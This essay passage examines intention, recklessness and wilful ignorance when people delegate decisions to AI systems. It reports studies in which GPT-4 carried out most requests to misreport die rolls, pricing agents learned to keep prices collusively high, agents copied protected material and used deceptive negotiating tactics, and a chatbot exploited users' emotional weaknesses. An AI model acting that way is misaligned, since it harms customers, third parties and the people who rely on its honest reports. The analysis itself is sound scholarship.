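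In *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Agule illustrates Sarch's argument with the case of Charles Jewell. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to pay Jewell to drive a car into the United States. Jewell was suspicious but gave the car only a cursory look. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana hidden behind the back seat. On Sarch's account, Jewell wrongly took the risk of carrying drugs and also violated his duty to find out whether he was carrying them. Together, these wrongs can show as little regard for other people's interests as knowingly carrying drugs would.

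Agule worries that this argument applies too widely. If Jewell had been unable to find the drugs however hard he looked, and had driven for two hours instead of a few minutes, thinking several times about what might be in the car, he would have had many opportunities to stop. If missed opportunities add up, he might then be as culpable as someone who knew, even though he did not avoid any knowledge. Agule accepts that he may be very culpable but thinks it would be wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* would extend the doctrine further, arguing that some egregious forms of reckless ignorance should also substitute for knowledge.

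Agule also asks why the law should pretend that people knew something when it could punish them for what they actually did. Jewell's crime could be treated as an aggravated form of recklessness. But US law apparently had no crime of recklessly carrying drugs, so Jewell might have gone free without the pretence. We don't need this pretence in moral judgement, because we can blame a principal for refusing to look without claiming that they knew what they would have seen.

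### Equally bad, but not intended

Even if wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge, it does not follow that the outcome was intended. The informed manager knew that complaints would come but did not intend them. A manager who suspects there will be complaints and avoids finding out can't be closer to intending them than one who is certain. Sarch accepts a similar limit in law, arguing that no form of culpable ignorance is enough by itself to justify treating a defendant as having acted purposely.

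The patients' departure is more complicated because it is a means of lowering the average. Suppose one manager reads plan B and approves it to lower the average, while another suspects how it works and signs it unread. Sarch's comparison requires two people who differ only in what they know. These managers also differ in what they intend, because the first has adopted a plan to lower the average by driving patients away. So even if wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, the second manager may not be as bad as the first.

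Some people might judge them equally bad anyway, but that would not show that they had the same intention, just as equal prison sentences do not show that a thief and a dangerous driver had the same aim. The manager who signs the plan unread intends to remain ignorant. Like the manager who had seen ten earlier plans, this manager also intends the departure only if they are counting on it.

### A dial between accuracy and profit

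A vague objective can make it easier to avoid thinking about the means. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60 cents.

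The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported their own rolls, and the other three each delegated the reporting to a machine in a different way. The table combines the main results with the last group's range, which comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

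| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to use the machine, and the results for those who used it were almost the same. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial to refer only to profit.

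Köbis and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. A dial lets them obtain false reports without asking for any. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules had to specify every false report and were still less honest than people who reported their own rolls. The researchers had not predicted this result. Cheating may be easier when a machine makes the report, even if the person knows exactly what the report will be.

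The researchers also expected more people to delegate in the second study when the method was vaguer, but about half of the participants delegated regardless of which method was available. The experiment is therefore little evidence that people delegated to the machine to hide from themselves what they were doing.

### What the people who chose profit had in mind

Nobody could change how the die landed, so people who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could earn more from the same rolls only if the machine reported them falsely. The false reports were therefore a means to earning more, not a side effect. By Duff's test of failure, someone who understood this and chose "maximize profit" to earn more intended the false reports, because the choice would have gained them nothing if the machine had reported every roll accurately.

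The dial differs from the clinic manager's instruction in this respect. A clinic can lower its average wait by adding an evening shift, so a manager who asks for a lower average isn't necessarily asking for harm. The dial also had "accuracy" written at the other end, so it was hard for people to overlook what they were giving up.

Some people may have taken "maximize profit" as an ordinary setting that the experimenters had approved, without considering how a machine could increase the profit from a die roll. They would not have intended the false reports, though they could have foreseen them with a moment's thought. An independent group's most common predictions about the example reports were accurate, which suggests that people who chose a dishonest set usually knew what they would get. The predictions are weaker evidence of what people who used the dial expected.

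Others may have half understood and kept the thought out of their minds. Sarch gives a similar example, in which a host's dislike of a guest with a seafood allergy unconsciously keeps the host from thinking to check the salad dressing. Sarch classes this as a kind of negligence because the host has no conscious suspicion, though we might call it wilful ignorance in everyday moral talk. A participant who consciously suspected that the machine would cheat, and deliberately avoided a chance to find out, would be wilfully ignorant in the stricter sense.

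The experiment doesn't show how many people belonged to each group. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. A better test would let participants preview the machine's ten reports for free before confirming their choice. Those who looked and went ahead would have intended the cheating. Anyone who turned the dial back after looking may not have realised what they were asking for. Refusing to look would suggest wilful ignorance, although some people might just be in a hurry.

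Later studies let people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the principals in the die-roll game said they had asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more than they asked humans. But GPT-4 complied more often than human agents did. It carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, compared with 42% for humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. A person's conscience may therefore stop them from carrying out a principal's dishonest instruction, but it would be a mistake to rely on the same protection from a machine.

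Explicitly telling the model not to misreport the rolls was the most effective safeguard, especially when the researchers added this to the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. This affects what we can expect of principals, because they have to think of a specific kind of wrongdoing before they can forbid it.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

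Pricing software is a more realistic test, because an instruction to maximise profit is normal in business and there are many honest ways to follow it. In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program set a price, received a profit, and gradually favoured the prices that had earned it the most, given the prices in the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

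The economists measured the result on a scale from ordinary competition to a perfect cartel:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0% means that the programs competed fully, and 100% means that they earned as much as a single monopolist would. Scores were typically between 70% and 90%, with an average of 85% in the main version. The average fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. A price cut therefore brought little lasting benefit. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which would be too slow for most real shops unless the programs were trained in a simulation.

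Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected the prices. For example, agents reminded that lower prices bring more sales set lower prices than agents without the reminder.

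Suppose the owner of some garden centres tells a pricing program to maximise profit, and it learns not to undercut a rival. The high prices are a means to profit, because the owner earns more when neither firm undercuts the other. An owner who had never heard of this possibility did not intend the high prices, and before the experiments it might have been unreasonable to expect a shopkeeper to think of it. An owner who chose the program because it was known to avoid price wars did intend them. A third owner, whose case falls between these two, suspects what the program is doing and tells a consultant not to examine how it responds to the rival. All three owners give the program the same instruction. As the results become better known, fewer owners can say that they had no reason to expect high prices.

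Competition law is less concerned with these differences because its main prohibitions require some form of coordination between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Firms do not violate these rules merely by watching each other and independently keeping their prices high. Two owners who use separate programs and have no contact may therefore escape liability, even if each hoped for this result.

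An agreement is easier to find when competitors use the same supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had agreed to share confidential information through it. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that competitors share, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or coercing someone to adopt a recommended price. The Max Planck Institute also mentions German petrol stations whose algorithms seemed to move prices in step with nearby competitors. It comments that such systems were probably given only vague profit goals and never told to cheat. If the owners had no agreement, the present rules leave a gap that better evidence about their intentions would not close.

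### Reading purpose from the objective

Two legal proposals from 2026 would make it harder for people to avoid responsibility by leaving the choice of means to an AI system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, begin with a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The agents can't be defendants, and the user can say the request was harmless.

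Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's objective as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. If a system scores well by getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence that its developer intended infringement. An objective such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" would instead suggest recklessness or negligence.

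An objective is stronger evidence that its writer wanted a harm when the score explicitly rewards that harm than when the harm merely improves the score. If the clinic's formula had awarded points for each complex case that stayed away, that would be strong evidence that whoever wrote it wanted those patients gone. A formula that contains only the average wait is much weaker evidence, since people choose averages for many innocent reasons. An instruction to maximise profit is weaker still, because almost every business wants profit.

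Courts already treat a manufacturer's internal risk studies as evidence that it knew of a danger, and Mukherjee and Chang compare a system's logs to these studies. But somebody at the company usually writes and reads a risk study, whereas a search may produce thousands of forecasts that nobody opens. If the clinic's system predicted that 20 patients would give up, the forecast shows that the manager could have found out, but not that the manager foresaw this outcome, much less intended it. Mukherjee and Chang describe this as a case of constructive knowledge, in which the law treats people as knowing what they should have known.

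### Recklessness in putting a system to work

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay focus mainly on the decision to deploy a system. A person can be reckless without foreseeing the exact harm. Gervais and Nay report experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures by changing their methods, and used deceptive tactics when negotiating. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, people who deploy agents in areas such as finance or healthcare can less plausibly claim they were unaware of the danger. They suggest that negligence may then apply mainly where nobody has yet documented the risk, because the industry or the AI capability is new.

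This approach suits delegated searches because it judges principals by a decision they actually made and avoids deciding whether the system had intentions. But principals are reckless only if they were aware of the risk, and published evidence alone can't prove that they were. A hospital's technology director has probably heard that agents exploit badly chosen targets, while the manager of a small clinic may not have. A manager who should have known but didn't is negligent rather than reckless. Knowing that AI systems are unpredictable in general is not enough for recklessness. If it were, every use of one would be reckless, which Gervais and Nay deny.

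They also suggest that courts could treat a refusal to test a system as wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, the principal must already have believed that harm was highly probable and taken deliberate action to avoid confirming it. Most people who skip a test do so to save money or because they expect the system to pass, which may be careless or reckless but is not wilful blindness.

Gervais and Nay go further when they discuss civil claims about product design. They say that if a chatbot's makers program it to maximise the time people spend with it, and it does so by exploiting their emotional weaknesses, the harm is no accident and the design goal has succeeded. They are right that the harm is no accident, because the objective selected for whatever kept people talking. But the makers may have expected the chatbot to keep people talking by being interesting. Civil law can reasonably make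 them pay for a foreseeable harm without deciding that they intended it, since compensation does not depend on blame the way punishment does.

Reusing an objective can also be more culpable than using it the first time. When the clinic's manager first asked for the lowest average wait, the fault was probably negligence, because the manager should have thought of the risk to patients with complex conditions. If the manager learns what happened and then runs the search with the same score at a second clinic, the manager already knows about that risk.
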